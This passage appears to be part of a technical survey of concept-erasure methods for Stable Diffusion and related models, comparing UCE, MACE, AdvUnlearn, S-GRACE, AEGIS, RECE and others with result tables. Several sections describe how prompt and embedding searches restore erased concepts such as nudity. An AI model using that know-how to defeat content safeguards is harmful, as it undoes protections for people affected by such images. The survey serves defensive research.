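The original solution is also invertible, so every output still has an input that produces it. For example, the input (−0.33, 1.33) gives (1, 0), the output the edit was supposed to erase.

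### What changes in the real matrices

*Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain 19 million weights in all. Conflicts between concepts are less severe in these matrices than in two dimensions, because a few concepts constrain only a few of the 768 directions and the added axes hold the remaining directions close to their old outputs. However, this also limits how far an erasure spreads. With a single target concept and no preserve list beyond the axes, another word's output moves in proportion to the overlap between its embedding and the target's, so a synonym with little overlap is hardly affected.

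Some of the real matrices compress 768 numbers into 320, so they can't be invertible, but the problem from the example remains. Since v_i* is W_old c_i*, the old matrix factors out of the formula, and Novello and Tonello write the solution W as W_old times a second matrix that depends only on the embeddings. That second matrix is square, generally invertible, and identical for the keys and values of every layer, so some embedding generally still gives the target concept's original keys and values throughout the U-Net. An embedding search could in principle find it, even if no prompt produces an embedding close to it.

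### UCE's own results

Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase the ten Imagenette classes one at a time, with no other classes on the preserve list. A classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of pictures on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u, against 78.2% before editing. Churches, the class ESD-u erased least well, were recognised in 8.4% of pictures with UCE. ESD-u erased more than UCE only for garbage trucks.

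These tests used prompts that name the object, which suits an edit to the name's keys and values. On the I2P prompts, many of which never mention nudity, UCE reduced nudity by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. The ESD paper reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u, so these figures are comparable only with each other. UCE did about as well as ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention. UCE changed ordinary pictures the least of the three. Its COCO pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.12 from the original model's, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u.

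UCE was also meant to handle many concepts at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put all the rest on the preserve list:

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Quality held with up to 100 artists erased but collapsed by 500. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But in the table, the preserve list shrinks as the erase list grows, so the collapse could come from erasing more artists, protecting fewer, or both. In another test, they erased only ten artists and varied the number preserved. Artists on neither list stayed nearly unchanged only when at least 500 others were preserved.

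A later experiment suggests that the preserve list matters a great deal. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues measured an FID of 77.72 after using UCE to erase 100 artists, with another 100 designated to be retained. Gandikota and colleagues had preserved 900. A claim that UCE can erase 100 concepts is therefore incomplete unless it states how many concepts were preserved.

### Suppressing attention to the concept

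Another way to edit cross-attention is to make the model ignore the concept's name. Each token has an attention map, which records how much weight every position in the picture gives it. Forget-Me-Not, a 2023 fine-tuning method, trains the cross-attention layers to shrink the values in the target concept's maps. It needs no anchor because it doesn't specify what the name should produce instead.

It performed poorly in Lu and colleagues' tests. They erased each of ten everyday object classes, such as airplanes and cats, and used CLIP to classify pictures made with the class name, with three synonyms, and with the names of the other classes:

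| Model | Erased class recognised | Synonyms recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

Forget-Me-Not hardly erased anything here. UCE erased the names better than ESD-u but the synonyms less well, as expected, since its edit acts on particular embeddings.

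Lu and colleagues give one reason why editing the name alone is not enough. CLIP's text encoder mixes information between a prompt's tokens before the U-Net receives them. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" in "puppy on the grass" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy, because the information had already spread to other tokens. Suppressing attention to a word may even shift weight towards those tokens, since the attention weights at each position must add up to one.

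MACE first remaps the keys and values of the words around the target concept. For the prompt "photo of airplane", it maps the keys and values of "photo" and "of" to those the same words have in "photo of sky". The calculation has the same form as UCE's, with a preserve term estimated from COCO captions. MACE does not remap the key and value of "airplane" at this stage, to avoid harming other concepts that share the word.

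In the next stage, which deals with the concept's name, MACE trains a separate low-rank adapter for each target concept. Each adapter is a change to W_k and W_v built from two thin matrices with few weights. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in them, and 50 training steps reduce the attention that those regions give to the name. Training concentrates on the later, less noisy part of generation because early on, a portrait of Bill Clinton is still a vague face that could become Bill Murray, and changes at that point would affect images of both men.

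Finally, MACE merges the adapters by solving another least-squares problem for a single matrix that gives each target concept the output its own adapter would give. This combines 100 adapters without simply adding them together.

When Lu and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised 4.3% of the erased people and 84.6% of 100 others they wanted to keep. The closed-form edit to the surrounding words had little effect by itself, and 67.8% of the erased people were still recognisable. Adding trained adapters and averaging them reduced that to 0.1%, but only 32.2% of the retained people remained recognisable. Merging the adapters by least squares instead gave 18.7% and 61.8%, and also focusing the training on the later steps gave the final 4.3% and 84.6%. Much of MACE's success therefore comes from the trained adapters, and least squares is most useful for combining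 them.

On the nudity test with I2P prompts, MACE's pictures contained 111 detected body parts, compared with 182 for UCE, 123 for ESD-u and 743 for the original model.

### Leaving a listed set untouched

Zhang and colleagues went back to the closed-form edit and asked why a concept on UCE's preserve list can still change. For one target concept c and a preserved concept p, they found that

(change in p's output) / (change in c's output) = |cᵀ N⁻¹ p| / |cᵀ N⁻¹ c|

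where N is the matrix that UCE inverts. Both outputs move along the same line, and p moves further the more it resembles c by this measure. Least squares minimises the total error, so it accepts some damage to p if that improves the fit elsewhere, as it did to the two preserved concepts in the illustration.

Their method, double projections, makes preservation a strict condition. The change ΔW = W − W_old has to give exactly zero for every embedding on the preserve list. To meet the condition, remove from c everything that a combination of preserved embeddings could produce, and call the remainder r. The smallest change that sends c to its anchor is then

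ΔW = W_old (c* − c) rᵀ / ‖r‖²

Since r is at right angles to every preserved embedding, multiplying ΔW by any of them gives zero. In the illustration with one preserved concept, r is (0.64, −0.48), and the resulting matrix is the same as with UCE. With both neighbours preserved, r is zero and no edit is possible. A 768-dimensional space allows much longer lists of preserved concepts, and Zhang and colleagues reduce very long ones to their main directions.

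This condition is one of the two projections in the name. The other is optional and builds the anchor by projecting the target concept onto a set of safe concepts. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead used a single fixed anchor for each object, and they used the same anchors for UCE.

They erased the ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time:

| Method | Erased class recognised | Loss of accuracy on the other nine |
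|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

UCE's average for erased classes is misleading because nearly all of it comes from golf balls (56%) and cassette players (12%). On the other eight classes, UCE averaged 1.3% and double projections 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two failures to UCE editing only the last token. When "ball" is mapped to "sphere", for example, the prompt still contains "golf". This can't be the whole explanation, since Gandikota and colleagues also edited only the last token and measured just 0.8% for golf balls. The choice of "sphere" as the anchor probably contributed.

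The gain in preservation is more convincing. With those two classes excluded, UCE still reduced recognition of the non-erased classes by 5.0 points on average, compared with 1.9 for double projections. Zhang and colleagues also reran one of the failed cases with every token edited (they describe the class as golf balls, but the figures match cassette players). Recognition of the erased class fell to 2.0%, close to their own method's result, but recognition of the other classes still fell by 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 for double projections.

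A strict constraint on the embeddings of preserved concepts didn't perfectly preserve those concepts in generated images. The embedding of "church" depends on its position in the prompt and the words around it, so the embedding that reaches the U-Net differs somewhat from the one on the preserve list.

### Removing most of the weights

Novello and Tonello started from a different failure, that UCE barely works on SDXL. This larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 340 million key and value weights instead of 19 million. After UCE edited SDXL to erase Van Gogh's style, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised it in 86% of pictures. They argue that UCE's penalty spreads the edit over the whole matrix in changes too small to matter.

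SPACE adds λ Σ|w| to UCE's objective, where w runs over all the weights in the matrix. This kind of penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero. The new objective has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces UCE's loss, then shrinks every weight by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would change sign. This takes under two minutes and leaves 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights at zero.

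SPACE erased more than UCE did. On the nudity prompts in I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.5 originally produced nudity in 66.9% of pictures. This fell to 39.4% after UCE, 21.1% after SPACE and 2.8% after SPACE with a stronger penalty. On SDXL, SPACE reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%.

However, the same edit reduced recognition of Picasso's style from 100% to 58%, a bigger loss than Van Gogh's, and of Warhol's from 98% to 74%. UCE had left both almost intact. This is probably because the penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to their change from the original, so it removes weights that other concepts need, whether or not they relate to the target. Novello and Tonello show that the erasure depends on this penalty, since repeating the steps without it had little effect. But the removed weights may not have been specific to the concept, and the edit may have weakened the prompt's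 influence on style in general.

### Can a linear edit preserve everything else?

All the edits above change W_k and W_v, so the change to a key or value is always ΔW times the embedding. Lee, Lim and colleagues argue in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (2025) that perhaps no such linear edit can preserve a wide range of concepts.

They first show that the change in a cross-attention layer's output is at most a constant times the size of ΔW e, summed over keys and values, where e stands for the prompt's embeddings. A small ΔW e therefore guarantees a small change. They then suppose that the embeddings of all the concepts to be kept form clusters, with centres μ_r, shares π_r and the same spread in every direction. The average of ‖ΔW e‖² over these embeddings is

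C ‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r ‖ΔW μ_r‖²

where C is the average spread. An edit can make the second term zero by leaving the centres untouched, which is what double projections does for the concepts on its list. But the first term is zero only if there is no edit at all, and it grows with the size of the edit. Erasing the target concept requires a large enough ΔW, so some disturbance to everything else seems unavoidable.

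The argument has two gaps. The first result is only an upper limit, so the output may change little even when the limit is high. The argument also assumes equal spread in every direction. For a single target concept, double projection changes an embedding only according to its component along r. If the concepts worth keeping vary little in that direction, the edit will disturb them much less than the formula predicts.

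Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these gaps matter in practice. A linear edit removed one object and left nine others nearly intact, with an average loss of 2.4 points. But those nine were on the preserve list, and Lee and colleagues are concerned with unlisted concepts. Lengthening the list may even harm unlisted concepts more, because r shrinks as preserved concepts overlap more with the target, and halving r doubles the size of ΔW. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven further classes, which lost 0.4 points on average. However, that test used FLUX, a newer model in which they edited the text encoder's embedding layer instead of cross-attention, and it is unclear from the paper whether the seven were on the preserve list.

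Lee and colleagues' experiments test unlisted concepts more directly. They erased 100 artists and then checked other artists and 100 celebrities. Lower CLIP scores are better for the erased artists, and higher ones are better for the others:

| Model | Erased artists (CLIP score) | Other artists (CLIP score) | Celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.63 | 28.96 | 90.9% |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 81.4% |
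| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 3.7% |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 10.8% |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 20.67 | 28.95 | 89.8% |

MACE preserved the other artists but lost nearly all the celebrities. When Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities instead of artists, MACE kept 84.6% of the other celebrities recognisable. They attribute such differences to its preserve list, which in the celebrity test contained other celebrities and COCO captions. ESD-x also changes only cross-attention weights, but it preserved most celebrities and degraded the other artists about as much as the erased ones. So a linear edit does not necessarily destroy distant concepts, though none of these three methods preserved both groups.

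Concept Pinpoint Eraser multiplies the linear change ΔW by a gate, a small trained module that takes the whole prompt as input and outputs values near zero unless the target concept is present. The same ΔW can then have a large effect for "Bill Clinton" and a negligible one for "Bill Murray". After the method erased 50 celebrities, a detector recognised them in 0.4% of their generated images and recognised the other celebrities in 88.3% of theirs.

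The fairest test of the theory is the version that Lee and colleagues trained without the gate but otherwise in the same way. In its images, 9.8% of the erased celebrities and 84.0% of the others were recognised, a moderate loss. The damage was greater for artistic styles, which are less closely related to the erased celebrities. Their CLIP score fell to 25.64, compared with 29.01 with the gate. This supports the claim that a linear edit has more trouble with diverse concepts, at least when it erases 50 at once. Zhang and colleagues erased one concept at a time, so their results don't show whether a strict preserve condition would work at that scale.

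A drawback of the gate for anyone who publishes weights is that it has to remain an extra module, and Novello and Tonello point out that users can detach added modules. A linear change can instead be added into W_k and W_v, where nothing marks it as separate.

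## Training against inputs that restore the concept

ESD and UCE erase a concept on text that the developer picks in advance, usually the concept's name, and rely on the edit generalizing to other inputs. Adversarial training relies less on this generalization because it searches during editing for inputs that still produce the concept and erases the concept on those too.

The idea comes from image classification, where developers make a classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures altered to fool it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, adapted it to concept erasure and called their method AdvUnlearn. (They are a different group from the developers of double projections.)

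### One problem inside another

Let c_e be the target concept's name and θ the weights under training. The inner problem is to find an input c* close to c_e for which the edited model predicts nearly the same noise as the original model does for the name:

c* = the c' near c_e that minimises E‖ε_θ(x_t, c') − ε*(x_t, c_e)‖²

E is the average over noisy images and noise levels. In the general formula, "near" means that only a limited number of tokens may differ. During training, AdvUnlearn searches continuous embeddings instead of words because gradients can update embeddings directly.

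The outer problem is to change the weights so that the concept disappears on the input just found:

L_ESD(θ, c*) = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c*) − [ε*(x_t) − η (ε*(x_t, c*) − ε*(x_t))]‖²

This is ESD's loss with c* in place of the concept's name. AdvUnlearn therefore trains toward the same kind of negatively guided prediction as ESD, and its loss is just as heuristic, but it applies the loss to a different set of inputs. Training alternates between the two problems because an input found for one set of weights may stop working once the outer step changes them.

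Adversarial training can find errors that remain after ESD's loss reaches zero. In the earlier numerical example, the original model predicted (0.5, −0.1) for the concept's name, and ESD's target at η = 1 was (−0.1, 0.3). Suppose ESD has learned that target exactly, so its loss is zero. Suppose also that the edited model still predicts (0.45, −0.05) for some other input, and that the original model makes the same prediction for this input as for the name. The inner objective for this input is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, compared with 0.52 for the name, so a good search would pick it. ESD's loss on it is 0.55² + 0.35² = 0.425, which gives the outer step a large error to reduce.

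### The first attempt and the retain set

Zhang and colleagues first combined the two problems directly, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the target concept. They measured the attack success rate with UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses a different objective from the training search, and the quality of ordinary pictures by FID on 10,000 COCO captions. Plain ESD had an attack success rate of 73.24% and an FID of 18.18. Adding adversarial inputs to the training lowered the rate to 43.48% but raised the FID to 26.48. The original model's FID was 16.70, so the increase over the original grew from about 1.5 points to almost 10.

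ESD's loss has no term for anything except the erased concept. With a single fixed name, the damage stays moderate. Adversarial training supplies a new input in every round, and each one changes weights that other concepts share. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term, which penalises the edited model for departing from the original on a retain set:

L = L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ E‖ε_θ(x_t, c̃) − ε*(x_t, c̃)‖²

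Here c̃ is a prompt from the retain set, and γ sets the weight of the term. The set has 243 prompts, each consisting of "a photo of" and the name of an everyday object from COCO. A language model first removes any prompts that might bring up the target concept. Each training step uses five of the remaining prompts, chosen at random.

When the U-Net was trained, the retain set improved image quality but undid most of the gain in robustness. FID fell to 19.88, and the attack success rate rose to 64.79%, less than nine percentage points below plain ESD's.

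### Moving the edit to the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues then trained the text encoder and left the U-Net alone. Their nudity experiments together cover most of the combinations:

| Part trained | Training | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | ESD on adversarial inputs | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | Adversarial inputs and retain set | 64.79% | 19.88 |
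| Text encoder | ESD | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | Adversarial inputs and retain set | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The last row is AdvUnlearn in its final form. Most of its advantage over ESD appeared only when training moved to the text encoder. Plain ESD in the text encoder had an even lower attack success rate, 3.52%, but it ruined ordinary pictures. No experiment trained the text encoder with the retain set but without adversarial inputs, so it is unclear how much of the final result comes from those inputs. They do seem to matter, because the attack success rate ranged from 21.13% to 45.07% when Zhang and colleagues kept the text encoder and the retain set but changed how the training search combined its embedding with the concept's name.

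They chose the text encoder partly because it has fewer weights than the U-Net, so training converges faster, and partly because earlier research had found that it controls much of a picture's content. Its position probably helps too, since every prompt passes through the encoder before it affects the picture, and one change there can affect many wordings.

The sample images fit this explanation. After AdvUnlearn erased garbage trucks, a prompt for a garbage truck in a parking lot produced an image of an ordinary parking lot. After it erased the tench, a kind of fish, a prompt for a baby tench in a pond produced an image of a baby in a pond. The encoder seems to have dropped the erased word and kept the others. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough to erase objects and styles. Erasing nudity required training many more layers, perhaps because so many different words can lead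 to it.

An edited encoder can also serve other models that use the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues took the one they had trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it, without further training, into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen:

| Model | Attack success rate, original encoder | With AdvUnlearn's encoder | Increase in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 2.4 |
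| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 4.4 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 3.8 |

The transfer worked well for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which closely resembles version 1.4, and much less well for the other two.

AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder and leaves the weights of the U-Net and the decoder unchanged. The edit changes which embeddings a prompt produces, but the U-Net can still draw the target concept from the original encoder's embeddings. The erasure therefore lasts only as long as the edited encoder stays in place.

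### Nudity, styles and objects

AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiffAtk much better than ESD for all six targets:

| Target concept | ESD: attack success rate | AdvUnlearn: attack success rate | ESD: FID | AdvUnlearn: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 18.18 | 19.34 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
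| Tench | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

AdvUnlearn also had a better FID than ESD, except for nudity. Much of that advantage probably comes from its retain set, which ESD lacks. Each object test used 50 prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is one prompt.

Some methods had lower attack success rates for nudity than AdvUnlearn but damaged image quality far more. EraseDiff had a rate of 2.11% but an FID of 233.31, and its pictures looked much alike whatever the prompt. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most closely tied to the concept, had a rate of 11.27% and an FID of 33.62. AdvUnlearn's pictures looked more realistic, with an FID of 19.34, but they matched their prompts only slightly better than SalUn's and less well than those of ESD or the original model. The CLIP scores were 0.290 for AdvUnlearn, 0.287 for SalUn, 0.302 for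 ESD and 0.311 for the original model.

The 21.13% attack success rate also depends on how the developer sets up the retain term. Lowering γ to 0.1 cut the rate to 13.18% and the CLIP score to 0.282, while raising it to 0.7 gave 36.63% and 0.300. The choice of retain prompts mattered about as much. Without the language model's filtering, the attack success rate rose to 38.03%. A filtered set built from ImageNet's object classes instead of COCO's gave 45.07%, with hardly any change in FID. A retain set can evidently protect part of the concept that the outer loss is meant to erase, even if none of its prompts name it.

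The main drawback is the training time. Each of the 1,000 training steps took 78.57 seconds on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, or about 22 hours in all. Most of that time goes into the inner search, which takes 30 gradient steps per training step. A version with one gradient step per search would take about three and a half hours. This version had an attack success rate of 28.87% and an FID of 19.92.

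### Making the inner search cheaper

The inner search is slow because its objective is an average over many noisy pictures, and the program has to partly generate each one. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares how several methods approximate this average. AdvUnlearn uses a new noisy picture for every gradient step. RACE, a 2024 method that searches for perturbed embeddings and trains the U-Net on them, uses one noisy picture for a whole search. In the paper's timings, RACE's inner searches took 30 minutes in total and AdvUnlearn's took 950 minutes.

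Reusing one picture makes the search less accurate. Yin and colleagues ran versions of the search on three models that ESD had only partly edited, then used CLIP to score how clearly the resulting pictures showed the concept. The average score was 26.22 for a search with 100 samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. Training on the less accurate inputs leaves more of the concept in the model that a later attack can recover.

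Their own method, S-GRACE, also uses a single sample, but it adds a term that keeps the input's meaning close to the concept's name:

L_adv = ‖n − ε_θ(x_t, c')‖² + λ [1 − sim(T(c_e), T(c'))]

The picture x_t shows the concept, n is the noise added to it, T is the original text encoder, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The first term is small if c' helps the edited model predict the noise in a picture of the concept. This uses the diffusion model as a classifier, since the description that best helps the model predict the noise is also the best label for the picture.

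With the added term, the single-sample search scored 24.73, almost as high as the search with ten. On another measure, which compared the pictures with those from the 100-sample search, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.614, compared with 0.644 for ten samples. In the finished method, however, the term cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on the nudity prompts from 73.94% to 12.68%.

S-GRACE also replaces ESD's loss with one that involves only the text encoder. If T_θ is the encoder under training, the loss for an adversarial input c' and a retained keyword c̃ is

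[1 + sim(T(c_e), T_θ(c'))] + α [1 − sim(T(c'), T_θ(c'))] + β ‖T(c̃) − T_θ(c̃)‖²

The first term moves the adversarial input's embedding away from the concept's name. The α term limits how far it moves, so that it ends up near a related meaning instead of an arbitrary one. This serves the same purpose as AGE's search for an anchor, without testing candidates. The β term preserves 16 keywords, picked by a language model, that often appear alongside the target concept but are unrelated to it. Setting either α or β to zero reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the FID rose to about 90 because the model no longer produced coherent pictures.

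Receler, another method from 2024, trains small modules added to the U-Net. Its inner search also produces adversarial embeddings. For nudity, Yin and colleagues' comparison looks like this:

| Method | Part trained | Adversarial embeddings used | Minutes | Attack success rate (UnlearnDiffAtk) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | None | 40 | 80.00% | 14.36 |
| RACE | U-Net | 1,000 | 72 | 47.00% | 16.05 |
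| Receler | Modules added to the U-Net | 500 | 90 | 42.25% | 14.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 800 | 1,170 | 21.13% | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 32 | 4 | 12.68% | 15.01 |

The original model's FID in this set-up was 14.05. Yin and colleagues measured some of the figures themselves and took others from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. The two methods that train the text encoder resisted the attack better than the three that work in the U-Net. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, whose training also has an adversarial stage, fell between the two groups at 30.28%.

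RACE's results depended heavily on the target. UnlearnDiffAtk restored Van Gogh's style on 4% of prompts and churches on 38%. Erasing garbage trucks with RACE also lowered the attack success rate to 4%, but the FID rose to 26.13, a sign of widespread damage to other pictures. Receler preserved ordinary pictures better and erased Van Gogh's style completely in this test, but the attack restored parachutes on 36% of prompts. On unmodified nudity prompts, Receler still produced nudity 26.76% of the time, compared with 14.00% for ESD.

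S-GRACE had the lowest attack success rates for the four objects, between 0% and 4%, although its FID was slightly worse than AdvUnlearn's for each. It did poorly on broader concepts. The attack still succeeded on 37.62% of prompts after S-GRACE erased violence, and on 73.47% after it erased illegal activity.

### Changing the training target as well

All of these methods search for inputs that restore the concept. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that the target of the loss is also part of the problem. They measured how far the model's noise predictions had shifted after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions shifted a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but little for three less closely related words. They concluded that a target built from one word doesn't cover the whole concept.

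ESD's target reverses whatever the concept's name adds to the prediction. AEGIS reverses what a learned input c' adds, and trains on an adversarial input c* as AdvUnlearn does:

L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c*) − [ε*(x_t) − η (ε*(x_t, c') − ε*(x_t))]‖²

To find c', AEGIS searches for an input whose prediction in the original model is close to both the original and edited models' predictions for the concept's name. Li and colleagues describe c' as an approximation to the centre of the concept, but the formula doesn't obviously lead there. A complete search would end halfway between the two predictions, where the sum of the squared distances is smallest. In the worked example, once the model has learned ESD's target, the point halfway between (0.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3) is (0.2, 0.1). This is the unconditional prediction, so there is nothing left to reverse. In practice, AEGIS takes only one search step per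 training round, so c' may never reach that point.

The evidence that the new target works is stronger than the explanation of why it works. In one experiment, ESD alone had an attack success rate of 76.05% for nudity. Replacing ESD's target with the learned one, while still training on the concept's ordinary name, lowered the rate to 26.06%. AdvUnlearn in the U-Net, which changes the input but keeps ESD's target, lowered it only to 64.79%. AEGIS, which changes both the input and the target, had a rate of 8.45%, which rose to 52.11% without the learned target.

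AEGIS also does without a retain set. Li and colleagues argue that a few hundred prompts can't represent everything that a model learned from a vast collection of images, and that such prompts may teach it parts of the target concept again. Instead they penalise the distance between the new weights and the old ones, ½‖θ − θ₀‖². If g_e is the gradient of the erasing loss and g_r = θ − θ₀ is the gradient of the penalty, the weights follow

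g_e − ω (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

whenever the inner product ⟨g_e, g_r⟩ is negative, and g_e alone otherwise. A negative product means that the erasing step would carry the weights further out in the direction in which they have already moved. The correction removes that part of the step completely when ω is 1 and leaves the rest. AEGIS starts with ω at zero, so that erasure comes first, and adjusts it during training.

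The penalty worked slightly better than a retain set. When Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with COCO prompts, the attack success rate rose from 8.45% to 9.93% and the FID from 17.43 to 18.15. AEGIS should also need much less compute per round than AdvUnlearn, because it carries both c* and c' over from one round to the next and updates each once per round.

The comparison with AdvUnlearn needs some care. Li and colleagues edited the U-Net with every method and therefore list AdvUnlearn at 64.79% for nudity, which is the rate for its U-Net version. The FID and CLIP score beside it match those of the text-encoder version. Against the text-encoder version's attack success rate of 21.13%, AEGIS is still ahead on nudity, but not on the other targets:

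| Target concept | AEGIS | AdvUnlearn in the U-Net (Li and colleagues) | AdvUnlearn in the text encoder (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8.45% | 64.79% | 21.13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 38% | 2% |
| Church | 6% | 58% | 6% |

Some other baseline figures are also doubtful. For Van Gogh's style, the rates listed for AGE, RECE and Receler under two attacks are identical to those for Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and ESD respectively. Yin and colleagues measured 0% for Receler under UnlearnDiffAtk, whereas Li and colleagues list 36%. AEGIS's own ablations are therefore better evidence than its lead over other methods.

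Attacks against AEGIS succeeded more often on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. The success rates were 26.76% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 16% for churches. AEGIS still did better on this model than the seven other methods tested.

### What the training can guarantee

Let S be the set of inputs that the inner search may choose from. The smallest value of the inner objective over S measures how close any of those inputs comes to restoring the original prediction. Proving that this value stays large would guarantee that no input in S brings the prediction back. That requires a lower bound on the value, and each input the search finds gives only an upper bound. Adversarial training can therefore provide good evidence of resistance to the inputs its search can reach, but it proves nothing about inputs in S that the search misses or about inputs outside S.

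AEGIS comes with two theorems about its training step. The first gives conditions under which the corrected step keeps reducing the erasing loss, and the second gives conditions under which it keeps the weights closer to the originals than an uncorrected step would. Both assume a smooth loss. The first also assumes a convex one, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a U-Net's loss isn't convex, and they offer the theorems as guidance for designing the training. Neither theorem covers how the model will respond to inputs that weren't used in training.

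Embedding searches show how much this matters. AdvUnlearn's own search works with embeddings, but CCE searches differently, by learning a new embedding from pictures of the target concept. Zhang and colleagues ran both CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk on AdvUnlearn:

| Target concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (prompt search) | CCE (embedding search) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
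| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Two other prompt searches never succeeded on more than 6% of prompts, so AdvUnlearn's resistance to words is fairly consistent. Its resistance to embeddings is much weaker, even though it trained on embeddings.

Yin and colleagues found higher CCE rates for nudity: 57.75% for AdvUnlearn, 59.86% for S-GRACE and 71.13% for RACE. S-GRACE therefore clearly outperformed AdvUnlearn under a prompt search but not under an embedding search. STEREO, which uses the same kind of search as CCE during training, had a rate of only 5.63%. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS with three attacks that all produce text prompts, so their results don't show whether it resists embedding searches.

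The inner search can also fail unnoticed during training. Yin and colleagues generated a picture from each adversarial embedding that S-GRACE had found and used CLIP to score how well it matched a description of the target concept. The average score was 20.22 for churches and 20.83 for illegal activity, both low compared with 27.66 for nudity. For churches, the pictures showed that the first two rounds had erased nearly everything, so later searches had little to find. For illegal activity, the search had missed the concept from the beginning. UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded on 4% of the church prompts and 73.47% of the illegal activity prompts.

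## Searching for what survives and erasing again

At every training step, AdvUnlearn searches for inputs that restore the erased concept. A developer can instead finish an edit, search for an input that still restores the concept, and edit the model again. RECE does this with closed-form edits, and STEREO does it with fine-tuning.

### Solving for the surviving embedding

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, started from a UCE edit that mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt. The edited model generated landscapes and other unrelated pictures when given that word. They looked for a different embedding that would make the edited model generate nudity again.

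Let c be the target concept's embedding and c' the one RECE is looking for. The new key and value matrices should turn c' into roughly what the old ones made of c, so RECE minimises

Σ_i ‖W_i,new c' − W_i,old c‖² + λ‖c'‖²

where i runs over the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer. Setting the derivative with respect to c' to zero gives the answer in one step:

c' = (λI + Σ_i W_i,newᵀ W_i,new)⁻¹ (Σ_i W_i,newᵀ W_i,old) c

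The search generates no pictures and never runs the U-Net. When Gong and colleagues gave c' to the edited model, it produced nudity again.

RECE then erases c' with a second edit of the same kind as the first. For each key or value matrix,

W_next = W_new (Σ_E c* c'ᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c' c'ᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

This is UCE's solution with c' replacing the concept's name and the current matrix replacing the original. As before, c* is the anchor, E is the list of concepts to erase, and P is the list of concepts to preserve.

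The λ term in the search is meant to protect other concepts. Without it, erasing c' badly degraded unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues keep c' short because they prove that the second edit changes nothing if c' is zero. However, an edit that changes little may also erase little, and the proof doesn't establish where the best balance lies. In their experiments, raising λ from 0 towards 1 brought ordinary pictures closer to the original model's, while remaining nudity didn't rise steadily.

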